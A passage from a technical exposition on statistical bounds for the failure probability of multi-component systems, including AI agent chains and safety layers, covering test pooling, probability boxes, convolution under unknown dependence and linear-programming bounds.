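| Series pair | 0.0244 | 0.0243 |
| Redundant pair | 0.0122 | 0.00015 |

For the series pair, the two figures differ only by the product of the marginals, which is tiny when failures are rare. An analyst gains almost nothing by assuming independence and may as well add the limits. For the redundant pair, assuming independence lowers the limit by a factor of 82. The system may fail on at most 1 case in 1,000. The redundant pair comfortably meets that requirement if A and B fail independently, but without that assumption, the tests don't establish whether it does.

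Knowing only the direction of the dependence does not help much. Suppose an analyst is sure that A and B, built on similar models, are at least as likely to fail together as independent components would be. This rules out values of *j* below the product of their individual failure probabilities, so the limit for the series pair falls from 0.0244 to 0.0243. The limit for the redundant pair stays at 0.0122, because its worst case, in which the failures coincide, is still possible.

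### Pooling the confidence from separate tests

The figure of 0.0122 is higher than necessary. Because *j* cannot exceed *a*, A's 95 per cent limit of 0.0099 also applies to the redundant pair, even without B's results. An analyst can reduce the limit further by using both sets of tests.

If A and B fail together on more than 1 case in 200, then each fails on more than 1 case in 200. The probability that A passes its 300 test cases and B passes a separate 300 is therefore less than 0.995^600, or 4.9 per cent. If both pass every case, a joint failure rate above about 0.0050 is implausible at the usual 95 per cent level, even if A and B always fail on the same cases.

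Buehler published the general method behind this argument in 1957, for the product of two small probabilities. *Buehler confidence regions and the comparison of diagnostic tests* (Dinev, 2015) extends it to other quantities and models. The analyst first ranks all possible test results from best to worst, then calculates, for each combination of true failure rates, the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed. The analyst discards any combination for which this probability is below 5 per cent. The upper limit is the highest system failure probability among the remaining combinations. Dinev proves that no smaller valid confidence region respects the same ranking.

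For A and B, a clean record is the best possible result, with probability (1 − *a*)^300 × (1 − *b*)^300. The combinations to keep are those for which

(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) ≥ 0.05^(1/300) = 0.9901.

On a graph of *b* against *a*, this region is almost exactly a triangle, with corners at the origin and at 0.0099 on each axis. The two separate limits instead give a square with sides of 0.0122, and at its far corner both failure rates are at their limits. If those were the true rates, the probability of seeing no failures in either test would be only 0.025 × 0.025, or about 1 in 1,600.

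The remaining step is to find the worst point in the region under the worst dependence:

- A redundant pair fails with probability at most min(*a*, *b*). This is highest where *a* = *b*, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/600), or 0.0050.
- A series pair fails with probability at most *a* + *b*. This is also highest where *a* = *b*, which gives twice the same number, or about 0.010.

Under independence, the limit for the redundant pair is the highest value of *ab* in the region, 0.000025. Pooling lowers the limits with or without the assumption of independence, but the gap between the redundant pair's two limits widens to a factor of about 200.

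The advantage of pooling grows with the number of components. For *m* components in series, each with 300 clean cases, the limit is *m*(1 − 0.05^(1/(300*m*))), which is 0.0099 for one component and stays below 0.0100 for any number of them. For *m* redundant components, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(300*m*)), the same as for one component with 300*m* clean cases. In the table, "separate" means the analyst combined individual limits by the Bonferroni rule. None of the figures depends on an assumption about how failures coincide.

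| Components | Series, separate | Series, pooled | Redundant, separate | Redundant, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.0122 | 0.0050 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.0152 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.010 | 0.0175 | 0.0010 |

Setting a separate limit for each component makes the bound on a redundant system's failure probability worse as the designer adds well-tested components, which cannot be right, whereas pooling makes the bound improve.

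A similar argument works for any fault tree. Let *N* be the smallest total number of clean tests for any set of components that would bring the system down if they all failed. Suppose the system fails with probability *q*. On each case where it fails, the failed components have at least *N* tests between them, so the sum of each component's number of tests times its failure probability is at least *qN*. The probability of an entirely clean record is at most *e* to the power of minus that sum, which is at most *e*^(−*qN*). This bound falls to 5 per cent when *q* is about 3/*N*, which is the rule of three again with *N* in place of the number of cases. For three components with 300 clean tests each, *N* is 300 in series and 600 in a two-out-of-three vote.

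To meet the requirement of 1 failure in 1,000 without assuming anything about dependence, a tester needs 1,498 clean cases for each component of a redundant pair and 2,995 for each component of a series pair.

If some cases fail, the limit depends on the choice of ranking, which the analyst has to make before seeing the results. One natural choice is to rank by the total number of failures, which gives a limit of 0.0079 for the redundant pair when there is one failure in the 600 cases.

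### When separate tests do not justify pooling

Pooling also assumes independence, but only between the results of A's and B's tests. A and B don't have to fail independently in use. Two copies of the same model would meet the requirement for pooling if a tester ran them on separately drawn cases. Many classical limits for system reliability require both kinds of independence. Hryniewicz, in *Confidence Bounds for the Reliability of a System from Subsystem Data*, reviewed such limits and simulated systems with dependent elements. The limits proved unsatisfactory for these systems, even though the elements were tested independently.

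A tester controls how the cases are drawn, so the requirement for pooling is easier to meet and to check. It can still fail, for example when A and B run on the same 300 cases and their failures coincide. B then always passes when A does, so B's clean run adds no evidence, and the limit for the redundant pair goes back up to 0.0099. The limit for the series pair stays at about 0.010 because each shared case directly tests the whole series system.

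Different cases from a common source cause the same problem. Suppose A's 300 cases and B's 300 are different variants of the same 30 templates. If the 30 happen to be easy, both components pass. If each template counts as one test, the limit for the redundant pair is 0.095, compared with 0.049 if each component had 30 separate templates. Two suppliers who take their cases from the same public benchmark may have this problem without knowing it.

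An analyst who doubts that the tests were independent can return to the separate limits. Srivastava includes the Bonferroni rule in R-BED for combining intervals, and the rule holds however the test results are related. It raises the limit for the series pair from 0.010 to 0.0244. For the redundant pair, the analyst can still use A's limit of 0.0099. Neither method can correct a fault that makes the individual limits wrong. For example, if one language model scored both tests and overlooks a certain kind of error, A and B may both have made that error many times in the 600 cases recorded as clean.

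## Probability boxes and their convolution under unknown dependence

The Fréchet bounds apply to events, which either happen or don't, but some systems fail because a total is too large. Suppose a monitor watches an AI agent and alerts an operator, who stops the agent. Detection takes up to a minute, the operator's response takes up to another minute, and the agent does lasting damage if more than 1.9 minutes pass before it stops. Neither stage can take that long on its own, so neither has a natural pass-or-fail test. The analyst has to add two durations that vary from case to case.

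A series pair fails with probability at most *a* + *b*, but after a few hundred tests the analyst has only a c-box for each of the failure rates *a* and *b*. Ferson and Sentz (2017), in *Dependence among probability boxes in fault trees*, handle this case by starting with boxes for the failure probabilities of the parts and working up the tree to a box for the whole system. Convolution means calculating the distribution, or bounds on the distribution, of a sum, product or other function of uncertain quantities.

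### What a p-box contains

A cumulative distribution function gives, for each value *x*, the probability that a quantity is at most *x*. A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of these functions, one lower and one upper. Troffaes and Destercke treat it as the set of all distribution functions that lie between the two in *Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling* (2011). On a graph, the upper function is the left edge of the box and the lower function is the right edge.

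An analyst can use the box to bound the probability that a quantity is below a given value, or to bound the value at a given percentile. In an example from Ferson and Siegrist, the quantity is below 10 with a probability between 0 and 25 per cent, and its 95th percentile is between 18.5 and 26. The slant of the edges represents randomness, and the distance between them represents ignorance. If the edges coincide, the box is an ordinary probability distribution.

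### Building a p-box from limited information

If the analyst knows only that a duration lies between *L* and *U*, the left edge jumps from 0 to 1 at *L* and the right edge at *U*. This assumes less than treating all values in the range as equally likely. Ferson and Siegrist describe a poll on a risk analysts' mailing list that asked for the sum of one quantity between 2 and 4 and another between 3 and 5. Half of those who replied treated the quantities as uniform and independent, which makes the probability that the sum is between 6.1 and 7.9 more than two thirds. The other half answered only that the sum is between 5 and 9, which is all that follows from the information given.

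Knowing the mean *m* as well narrows the box. If a share *s* of cases take longer than *t*, and no case takes less than *L*, the mean is at least *L* + *s*(*t* − *L*), so *s* can be at most (*m* − *L*)/(*t* − *L*). This and the matching argument from the other end of the range give the two edges:

- right edge: 0 for *t* below *m*, then (*t* − *m*)/(*t* − *L*), and 1 from *U* onwards;
- left edge: 0 for *t* below *L*, then (*U* − *m*)/(*U* − *t*), and 1 from *m* onwards.

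If detection takes between 0 and 1 minute and averages 0.5 minutes, at most 0.5/0.9, or 56 per cent, of detections take longer than 0.9 minutes. Similar formulas exist for a known range and median, a known mean and variance, and several other combinations.

Measured durations also give a probability box. Ferson and colleagues use the rule that *n* random measurements divide the scale into *n* + 1 gaps, and the next value is equally likely to fall in any of them. After 19 measured response times, the next one has a 1 in 20 chance of being longer than all of them, and it could then be as long as the longest possible response.

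A c-box has the form of a p-box, so the analyst can use its edges unchanged. But its heights are confidence levels, which affects how to interpret the result.

### Convolution under independence

To add two independent quantities, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Cut each box horizontally into *n* slices of equal height. Each slice has probability 1/*n*. It runs from the left edge at the slice's bottom to the right edge at its top.
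2. Pair every slice of one box with every slice of the other. Add the two lower ends and the two upper ends to get an interval for the total.
3. Give each of these *n*² intervals the product of its slices' probabilities, 1/*n*².
4. Sort the lower ends to form the left edge of the new box, and sort the upper ends to form the right edge.

Suppose detection and response times are independent, each uniform between 0 and 1 minute, and their total must not exceed 1.9 minutes. With ten slices per distribution, only one of the 100 pairs can exceed this deadline, the pair made up of both top slices. Its total lies between 1.8 and 2.0 minutes, so the probability of missing the deadline is between 0 and 0.01. With 100 slices per distribution, the probability is between 0.0045 and 0.0055. The exact probability is 0.005, the area of a right triangle with two sides of 0.1. Coarser slices widen the interval,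 but it always contains the exact probability.

### Convolution under unknown dependence

The third step multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the durations are independent. They may well not be, because an action that is hard for the monitor to recognize may also be hard for the operator to understand.

Kolmogorov asked what can be said about the distribution of a sum when nothing is known about the dependence, and Makarov published the answer in 1981. Let *F* and *G* be the cumulative distribution functions of *X* and *Y*. The probability that *X* + *Y* is at most *z* is

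- at least the largest value of max(*F*(*x*) + *G*(*y*) − 1, 0),
- at most the smallest value of min(*F*(*x*) + *G*(*y*), 1),

taken over all *x* and *y* that add up to *z*.

Both limits come from the Fréchet bounds. The analyst divides the 1.9 minutes into an allowance *x* for detection and an allowance *y* for the response. If both stages finish within their allowances, the total meets the deadline, and this has probability at least *F*(*x*) + *G*(*y*) − 1. This holds for every division, so the analyst can choose the one that gives the highest lower limit. The upper limit holds because the total can meet the deadline only if at least one stage finishes within its allowance, which has probability at most *F*(*x*) + *G*(*y*). When the inputs are p-boxes, the analyst uses their right edges in the first formula and their left edges in the second.

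If detection and response, whose durations are both uniform, are each allowed 0.95 minutes, each has a 5 per cent chance of overrunning. The chance of missing the deadline is therefore at most 10 per cent whatever the dependence, which is 20 times the chance under independence. No other division of the time between them gives a smaller upper bound.

The bound is sharp. Suppose the response takes more than 0.9 minutes whenever detection does, and among those cases the slowest detections are paired with the fastest responses. The two durations can then total just over 1.9 minutes in almost a tenth of all cases.

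Williamson and Downs turned the formulas into a practical algorithm in 1990. Cut both boxes into *n* slices as before, numbered from the bottom. Let *x*(*j*) and *y*(*j*) be the right ends of the *j*th slices. The right end of the total's *i*th slice is the smallest value of

*x*(*j*) + *y*(*n* + *i* − *j*), for *j* from *i* to *n*.

*X* exceeds *x*(*j*) with probability at most (*n* − *j*)/*n*, and *Y* exceeds *y*(*i* + *n* − *j*) with probability at most (*j* − *i*)/*n*. Their total therefore exceeds *x*(*j*) + *y*(*i* + *n* − *j*) with probability at most (*n* − *i*)/*n*, the bound needed for the *i*th slice. The left end of the *i*th slice is the largest value of *x*(*j*) + *y*(*i* + 1 − *j*) for *j* from 1 to *i*, where *x* and *y* now denote left ends.

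With ten slices, this takes 55 additions for each edge. The right ends for the total are 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 2.0. Only the top slice can exceed 1.9, so the upper bound on the probability of exceeding 1.9 is again 0.10. Ferson and Siegrist note that the calculation takes less computation than a simulation that assumes independence.

Gray, Hose and colleagues (2021), in *Dependent Possibilistic Arithmetic Using Copulas*, set out these formulas for any operation whose result never falls when either input rises. To subtract, the analyst first changes the sign of one quantity. The same formulas can include partial knowledge, such as positive dependence, which here means that both durations are short together at least as often as they would be under independence. For two uniform durations, the possible answers are:

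| Dependence between detection and response | Chance that the total exceeds 1.9 minutes |
|---|---|
| Opposite: the longer one is, the shorter the other | 0 |
| Independent | 0.005 |
| Always equal | 0.05 |
| Positive, but otherwise unknown | 0.0025 to 0.0975 |
| Unknown | 0 to 0.10 |

Perfect correlation between the durations gives only half the maximum chance of missing the deadline. If the durations are equal up to 0.9 minutes and follow the worst arrangement above that, their correlation is about 0.998 and the chance of missing the deadline is 0.10. Rearranging the shorter durations can lower the correlation to −0.46 without changing that chance, so a measured correlation of zero does not rule out the worst case. Ferson and Siegrist reach the same conclusion with two quantities uniform between 1 and 25. The chance that the sum is below 10 is about 5 per cent under independence and up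 to a third if the dependence is unknown, and knowing that the correlation is zero hardly narrows the box. They warn that simulations that vary only the correlation can badly understate the risk in the tails.

### Models with several inputs

Adding quantities two at a time can make the result too wide. For example, suppose three stages each take a uniformly distributed time between 0 and 1 minute, and the deadline for all three is 2.9 minutes. Applying the pairwise formula twice limits the chance of missing the deadline to 0.10. But in any fraction *w* of cases, each stage averages at most 1 − *w*/2 minutes, so the total averages at most 3 − 1.5*w*. For the total to exceed 2.9 in all those cases, *w* must be below 0.067, which is the true limit.

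The method in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, June 2026) avoids this by treating all the inputs together. It cuts each input's box into slices and forms a cell from every combination of slices. The analyst then finds the smallest and largest output the model can produce in each cell. The model can be any function, and the analyst only needs to be able to run it.

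The cells and their outputs then stay fixed, and only the probability assigned to each cell depends on how the inputs are related. Under independence it is the product of the slices' probabilities, and a copula would supply a different set of values. If the dependence is unknown, the cell probabilities become free variables, subject to these conditions:

- none is negative;
- for each slice of each input, the cells that contain the slice add up to its probability.

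For each output threshold, one linear program minimizes the total probability of the cells whose output is certainly below the threshold. Another maximizes the total probability of the cells whose output could be below it. Repeating this for many thresholds produces both edges of the output box. This is Hailperin's method for events, with slices in place of passing and failing. In the deadline example with ten slices, only one cell can exceed 1.9 minutes, and its probability can't be more than 0.1, the probability of each slice that forms it.

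Iskandar applied the method to a model of livestock imports, in which an inspector tests ten animals before admitting a herd. The infection rate was between 0.0002 and 0.0032 with a median of 0.0016, and the cost of an outbreak was between 5 and 20 million with a mean of 10 million. The sensitivity and specificity of the test had precise distributions. Twenty slices for each of the four inputs gave 160,000 cells. These are four of the eleven scenarios:

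| Assumption about dependence | Chance that the loss exceeds 3 million | Median loss (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs independent | 0 to 0.477 | 0.308 to 2.912 |
| Gaussian copula between infection rate and cost | 0 to 0.464 | 0.308 to 2.856 |
| Unknown between infection rate and cost | 0 to 0.502 | 0.308 to 3.024 |
| Unknown between those two inputs and the test's accuracy | 0 to 0.525 | 0.308 to 3.080 |

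Iskandar concludes that dependence materially affected the results, but the effect is modest. Most of the width remains under independence, because the analyst knows so little about the infection rate and the cost. In this model, better data on those two inputs would probably help more than studying their dependence. This may not hold for rare failures, because dependence matters most in the tails, and a loss above 3 million has a worst-case probability close to one half.

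The figure of 0.525 isn't the full assumption-free limit either, because that scenario still treats infection rate and cost as independent. None of the eleven scenarios leaves every relationship open. The results also contain some numerical error. When Iskandar left only the relationship between sensitivity and specificity open, the upper limit was 0.475, slightly below the 0.477 for independence. An exact calculation could not give that result, because unknown dependence includes independence as a special case.

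The main obstacle is the number of cells, since twenty inputs with five slices each would produce about 95 trillion. For a long chain of stages, the pairwise algorithm needs much less computation, and its result is still valid, though it may be wider than necessary.

### Impossible distributions and repeated variables

One objection to p-boxes is that they contain distributions nobody believes in. For example, the total of the two uniform durations has a mean of exactly 1 minute, whatever their dependence. The left edge of its p-box under unknown dependence is the uniform distribution from 0 to 1 minute, and the right edge is the uniform distribution from 1 to 2 minutes. An analyst who had only the box could conclude only that the mean lies between 0.5 and 1.5 minutes.

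This matters less for a deadline, which is a single threshold. For each point on the box's edges, some dependence attains it or comes arbitrarily close, so the bound at any single threshold is sharp. But because no single dependence attains every point, the bounds become unnecessarily wide when the analyst calculates a mean from the box or uses it in a further step.

The remedy is to record the mean, variance or shape along with the box's edges, which the definition used by Ferson and Siegrist allows. Suppose the analyst knows only that detection and response each take between 0 and 1 minute and average half a minute. Convolving the two boxes limits the chance of missing a 1.9-minute deadline to 0.556. Using the means directly lowers that limit to 1/1.9, or 0.526, because the total time averages 1 minute.

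The other objection concerns formulas in which a quantity appears more than once. *What's Z-X?* (Gray, De Angelis and colleagues, 2021) starts from the sum *Z* = *X* + *Y*. Subtracting *X* from *Z* should give back *Y*, but software that doesn't record how *Z* was calculated treats *Z* and *X* as separate quantities. If *X* and *Y* both lie between 0 and 1, it calculates a range of −1 to 2 for *Z* − *X*.

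Convolution under unknown dependence gives a box that is too wide but still contains the true distribution, whereas assuming independence can give a box that excludes it. For example, if *X* is uniform on [0, 1], *X* − *X* is always zero, but treating the two copies of *X* as independent gives values spread between −1 and 1.

Analysts can often rewrite the formula so that each quantity appears once. If *a* and *b* are each between 0 and 0.5, calculating *a* + *b* − *ab* term by term gives −0.25 to 1. The equivalent expression 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) gives the correct range, 0 to 0.75. When no such expression exists, the software can track the dependence each step creates. Iskandar's method largely avoids the problem because it evaluates the whole model in each cell, although finding the exact minimum and maximum in a cell may be difficult.

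### Confidence after convolution

Ferson and colleagues calculate that if a formula uses seven 95 per cent confidence intervals, the probability that all seven are correct is just under 70 per cent if they are independent and may be as low as 65 per cent if they are not. Raising the confidence level of each interval to compensate widens the result. In their example, which compares the means of two small samples, this method gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.37 to 6.67 for the difference, while convolving the two confidence distributions gives 1.10 to 5.94.

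Balch's proof that c-boxes keep their guarantee requires independent test data but, like pooling, does not require the components to fail independently in use. For the running example, the analyst can therefore take the Fréchet upper bound for each pair and convolve the c-boxes for *a* and *b*, which gives these 95 per cent limits:

| | Independent test data | Unknown dependence between the data |
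|---|---|---|
| Series pair, *a* + *b* | 0.0157 | 0.0244 |
| Redundant pair, min(*a*, *b*) | 0.0050 | 0.0099 |

The limits for the redundant pair match those from pooling the tests and from using one component's results alone. For the series pair with independent data, pooling gives a smaller limit than convolution, 0.010. Convolution gives a larger limit because the right edge of each c-box allows for one more failure than the tester saw, and summing two c-boxes adds both allowances. The extra width grows with the number of components. For ten in series, convolution gives 0.052, while pooling still gives 0.010. Convolution is more useful when the components have different numbers of tests and failures, because it provides limits at every confidence level without the analyst having to rank all possible results in advance.

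When the dependence between the data is unknown, the limit for the series pair equals the Bonferroni limit. Makarov's formula divides the permitted 5 per cent error between the two components in the most favorable way, which here is 2.5 per cent each. If the analyst fixes this division before testing, the guarantee holds however the data are related. In general, though, the division depends on the test results, and researchers who work on c-boxes have listed as an open question whether c-boxes keep their guarantee in such calculations. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this question by fixing the share of the error for each measured quantity in advance, calculating ordinary intervals, and taking the worst joint distribution consistent with all of them. Their proof makes no assumption about dependence between components.

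An analyst can easily count the same data twice by mistake. If a chain calls component A at two different steps, the chain's failure probability is at most 2*a*, so its 95 per cent limit is twice A's limit of 0.0099, or about 0.020. Entering A's c-box twice and convolving as if the boxes were independent gives 0.0157, which has only about 91 per cent confidence.

The guarantee also depends on the type of calculation. It can fail for a ratio of two means if the denominator's c-box extends to both sides of zero, and similar problems can arise in other calculations that don't consistently rise or fall with each input. These problems don't affect the limits above, because failure probabilities are never negative, and their sums, products and minimums never fall when one of them rises.

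An analyst should not treat a convolved c-box as a probability distribution for the system's failure rate. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) proves that any probability distribution expressing uncertainty about a fixed quantity will regularly give a high probability to some false claims. In satellite tracking, for example, poorer data can lower the calculated probability of a collision.

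A similar error can occur with components that never fail. Suppose ten such components each pass 300 cases. With a uniform prior for each, the posterior gives a 95 per cent probability that their failure rates add up to more than about 0.018. The true sum is zero, so repeating the tests would always produce the same error. The convolved c-box gives this claim no confidence, because its left edge remains at zero.

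Convolution also can't correct for wrong inputs. Nikolov and Hristov (2026), in *Imprecise probabilistic subset simulation for rigorous bounding of the failure probability*, modified a method that estimates the probability of a rare failure as a product of larger probabilities. The original method assumed independence in its sums and products, and they used convolution under unknown dependence instead. In 100 repeated runs on a test function, at one setting of the computing budget, the new 95 per cent intervals contained the target value 51 times, compared with fewer than 10 times for the original method's intervals. Dropping the independence assumption greatly improved coverage, but it was still far below 95 per cent, probably because the boxes did not account for the random sampling that produced them.

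## Tightening the bounds with measured joint failures

Running components on the same cases is the most direct way to find out whether they fail together. In the handoff experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the two agents' marginal failure rates alone showed only that the chain's failure rate was between 39.4 and 76.6 per cent. Counting the joint failures gave an estimate of 40.3 per cent, with a margin of error of just over one percentage point.

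For two components, the joint failure rate is the only missing number. Three components have three pairs and one triple, and ten have 45 pairs, 120 triples and many larger combinations. A team may have measured only some of these, for example because it added a new filter to a system it had already tested. It can still find the smallest and largest system failure probabilities among all joint distributions that match the marginals and the joint failure rates it has measured. This interval is never wider than the one from the marginals alone, and it is often much narrower.

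### Three layers with measured pairs

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every plan an AI agent makes should pass through three safety layers. Its example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. A user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules, an operational layer checks whether the robot is certified for its surroundings, and a functional layer controls its movements. The robot is safe only if all three layers work, so they form a series system.

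In their illustration, the layers fail on 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08 of cases, and each pair fails together on 0.02. The marginals add up to 0.23, so on their own they guarantee only that the robot is safe on at least 0.77 of cases. To use the pairs as well, let *t* be the probability that all three layers fail. The probability that at least one fails is then

0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 − 3 × 0.02 + *t* = 0.17 + *t*.

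Since *t* cannot be negative or exceed the joint failure rate of any pair, it lies between 0 and 0.02. The robot is therefore safe on 0.81 to 0.83 of cases. The fraction can be 0.83, if the three pairs fail together on separate cases, or 0.81, if they fail together on the same cases.

The limits on *t* are not always this simple. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, gives the general rule for three components with marginals *a*, *b* and *c* and pairwise joint failure rates *q*(*ab*), *q*(*ac*) and *q*(*bc*):

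- *t* is at least 0, and at least *q*(*ab*) + *q*(*ac*) − *a*, with the matching conditions for *b* and *c*;
- *t* is at most the smallest of the three pairwise rates, and at most 1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*) + *q*(*ab*) + *q*(*ac*) + *q*(*bc*).

The same reasoning works for other arrangements of the three layers. These are the possible failure probabilities:

| Arrangement | Marginals alone | Marginals and pairs |
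|---|---|---|
| Series: one failed layer is enough | 0.10 to 0.23 | 0.17 to 0.19 |
| Two-out-of-three vote: two must fail | 0 to 0.115 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Redundant: all three must fail | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.02 |

Measuring pairs does not always tighten the bounds this much. Li describes three components that each fail on 50% of cases, with each pair failing together on 27%. The correlation between any two is only 0.08, yet the share of cases where at least one component fails could be anywhere from 73% to 96%. No amount of data on pairs could narrow that range, because where the true value falls within it depends on how often all three fail together.

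### A ceiling presented as a floor

Bensalem and colleagues also use the pairs, adding the three joint failure rates to 0.77, but they present the result, 0.830, as a lower bound on safety when it is an upper bound. Their own table gives a lower exact probability of safety, 0.826, when they assume that all three layers fail together on 0.004 of cases.

The mistake is to miscount the cases on which all three layers fail. Each such case adds three to the sum of the failure counts, but it also belongs to all three pairs, so subtracting the pairs removes it three times and it no longer counts as a failure. By Bonferroni's inequalities, the sum of the marginals is an upper limit on the probability that at least one component fails. The sum of the marginals minus all the pairs is a lower limit on that probability, so it gives only an upper limit on safety.

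In this example the error is at most two percentage points, but it grows when the layers share more failures. The user layer fails on only 0.05 of cases, so if every pair of layers failed together on 0.05 of cases, both other layers would fail whenever the user layer did. The robot would then be safe on 0.87 of cases, but the formula gives 0.92. Bensalem and colleagues state that the formula remains valid for pairwise rates up to 0.077, although no pair that includes the user layer can fail together on more than 0.05 of cases.

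The paper also gives a third figure, 0.857, by multiplying the user layer's success rate by the success rates of the later layers on plans that earlier layers have passed. This method is exact if the inputs are right, but the result is above the true ceiling of 0.83. The inputs imply that the user and operational layers fail together on 0.043 of cases, not 0.02, so the two calculations describe different systems. The numbers are illustrative and no deployed robot relies on them, but anyone who applied the formula to real measurements would overstate safety if all three layers sometimes failed together.

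Li calls this way of subtracting overlaps "a natural guess" but shows that it can be badly wrong. If three components always fail on the same cases, with probability *p*, the formula gives 3*p* − 3*p* = 0, although the probability that at least one fails is *p*.

### Subtracting only some of the pairs

Hunter (1976) and Worsley (1982) published a valid upper bound on the probability that at least one component fails, using the joint failure rates of pairs. If each component is a dot, the bound uses pairs joined by lines that leave exactly one route between any two dots. These lines form a spanning tree, which has *m* − 1 lines for *m* components. The bound is the sum of the marginal failure rates minus the sum of the joint failure rates of the pairs joined by lines.

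If *k* components fail on a case, the sum of the marginals counts that case *k* times. A tree has at most *k* − 1 lines among any *k* dots, since one more line would create a second route between two dots. The subtraction therefore removes at most *k* − 1 of the counts, so every case with a failure is still counted at least once.

Any tree connecting the three layers has two lines, so the upper limit on failure is 0.23 − 0.04 = 0.19, which matches the sharp limit already found. Li proves that with three components the best tree always gives the sharp upper limit. When the pairwise rates differ, the analyst subtracts the rates on the tree with the largest total. Suppose the marginals sum to 0.18 and the pairs fail together on 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 of cases. Subtracting the two largest rates gives an upper limit of 0.11. If all three components fail together on 0.01 of cases, the true failure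 probability is 0.10.

A tree for ten components needs measurements for only nine of the 45 pairs, and measuring even one pair gives a tighter bound than the plain sum. Without tests that run the care robot's user and functional layers together, the lower bound on its safety would still be 0.81, and the upper bound would rise from 0.83 to 0.84.

Reliability engineers have used this bound for hardware whose parts may fail together. One calculation covered an aircraft's missile-launching system, which had nine subsystems, each tested 130 to 330 times. The engineers counted one imaginary failure for each subsystem that had none, then added up the subsystem failure rates to get a bound of 0.065. They then supposed that the avionics and power subsystems had failed together once in 130 joint tests, which lowered the bound to 0.057. Their method averages the bound with the failure rate in tests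 of the complete system, giving more weight to the more precise of the two.

The complete system had failed in 14 of 205 tests, a rate of 0.068, which was higher than both supposed upper bounds. The difference could easily be due to chance. It does not contradict the inequality, which holds for the true failure rates. But the engineers had entered point estimates, most of them based on a single failure. An upper bound calculated from point estimates can be too low, so a valid bound has to allow for sampling error in every rate it uses.

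### The linear program with sampling error

Bhardwaj and colleagues published a method in August 2026 that does this for any combination of measured rates. It extends Boole's linear program, in which *x*(*T*) is the probability that exactly the components in the set *T* fail. With four components there are 16 such patterns. The probability that every component passes is *x*(∅), where ∅ is the set with nothing in it. To find a lower limit on that probability at 95 per cent confidence, the analyst takes these steps:

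1. Choose *J* sets of components that have run on the same cases. A set can be a single component, a pair, a triple or something larger.
2. For each set, count the cases on which all its components passed, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of this. Give each end of each interval an error probability of 0.05/(2*J*).
3. Require that the *x*(*T*) are not negative, that they add up to 1, and that for each chosen set, the patterns in which all its components pass add up to a probability inside its interval.
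4. Find the smallest value of *x*(∅) that meets these conditions.

The intervals form a box with one dimension for each measured rate, and the last step searches every joint distribution whose rates lie in the box. For a different arrangement, such as a vote, the analyst keeps the same conditions but maximizes the total probability of the patterns of component failures that make the system fail.

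The minimum is a valid lower bound with at least 95% confidence. By the Bonferroni rule, the probability that any of the *J* intervals is wrong is at most 0.05. If none is wrong, the true joint distribution is among those the program searches, so the minimum cannot be higher than the true value. Test cases must be independent for this to hold, but component failures can be dependent.

As in Boole's program, the bounds are sharp when the measured rates are exact. With real data they may be looser than necessary, because the box is only one way to allow for sampling error and other valid methods may give a higher floor from the same tests.

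Splitting the permitted error among more rates widens every interval, so adding a rate could in principle lower the floor even though it adds information. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a second version that avoids this. The analyst decides at the start on the largest collection of rates that might be useful and splits the error among all of them, whether or not the program uses them. Adding a rate from that collection to the program can then only raise the floor or leave it unchanged.

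### The test with four workers

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the program with four AI workers that ran the same model on the same 717 retail and financial tasks, without seeing one another's output. The workers formed a three-out-of-four vote, but the test concerned the probability of a stricter outcome, that all four pass. This happened on 382 tasks, or 53.28 per cent.

The marginals would have been useless here. For four components, the floor from marginals alone is zero unless the average pass rate is above 75 per cent, and in the handoff experiment the same model passed only about 61 per cent of similar tasks. The researchers therefore added the six pairs, and then the four triples as well:

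| Rates used | Range if the measured rates were exact | Floor at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 single workers and 6 pairs | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.2455 |
| The same and 4 triples | 0.527 to 0.534 | 0.4116 |

The triples narrowed the exact range by 86 per cent and raised the floor by almost 17 percentage points. In the version that fixes the collection of rates in advance, the floor was slightly lower with pairs, at 0.2357, and unchanged with triples.

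Without sampling error, pairs alone would almost have determined the answer, so most of the gap between the floors and the observed rate of 0.5328 comes from the box of confidence intervals. With triples, the box has 14 intervals, each with 99.6 per cent confidence. The program can set every rate to its least favorable value at the same time, although the 14 estimates come from the same tasks and tend to be too high or too low together. Test cases that resemble one another would widen the box further. When the researchers repeated the calculation with a design effect of 1.5, larger than any they had measured, the floor with triples fell to 0.385.

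The researchers knew which tasks all four workers had passed, so an analyst can instead apply the Clopper–Pearson formula directly to the 382 joint successes in the same 717 tasks. This gives a one-sided 95 per cent lower limit of about 0.50, well above the program's 0.41. The method is also much simpler, needing one interval instead of 14, and it assumes nothing more about dependence.

### When to use the program

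It is better to count the system's failures directly when all the components have been run on the same cases, as Bhardwaj and colleagues also recommend. But their software uses the linear program unless the user states that the complete system was run, because a table of passes and failures can look the same whether or not it was. A user who forgets to state this gets a floor that is valid but lower than necessary. If the software used the direct count by default, a user who forgot to say that the complete system had not been run could get an unjustified floor.

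The program is worth using when subsets of the components have run together but the whole system has not. One supplier may have tested components A, B and C together, and another B, C and D. The proof adds up error probabilities, so each rate can come from a different test with a different number of cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not try the program on data like this, and the floor would be lower than in their test if fewer triples were measured.

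All the tests must also represent the same conditions of use. This is a particular problem for chains, because each component's input depends on the components before it. In the handoff experiment, the downstream agent failed on 37.2 per cent of tasks when the upstream agent ran the same model. When a much stronger model, Grok 4.5, ran upstream, the same downstream model failed on 5.9 per cent. A joint failure rate measured with one upstream model therefore cannot be assumed to hold for a chain with a different one.

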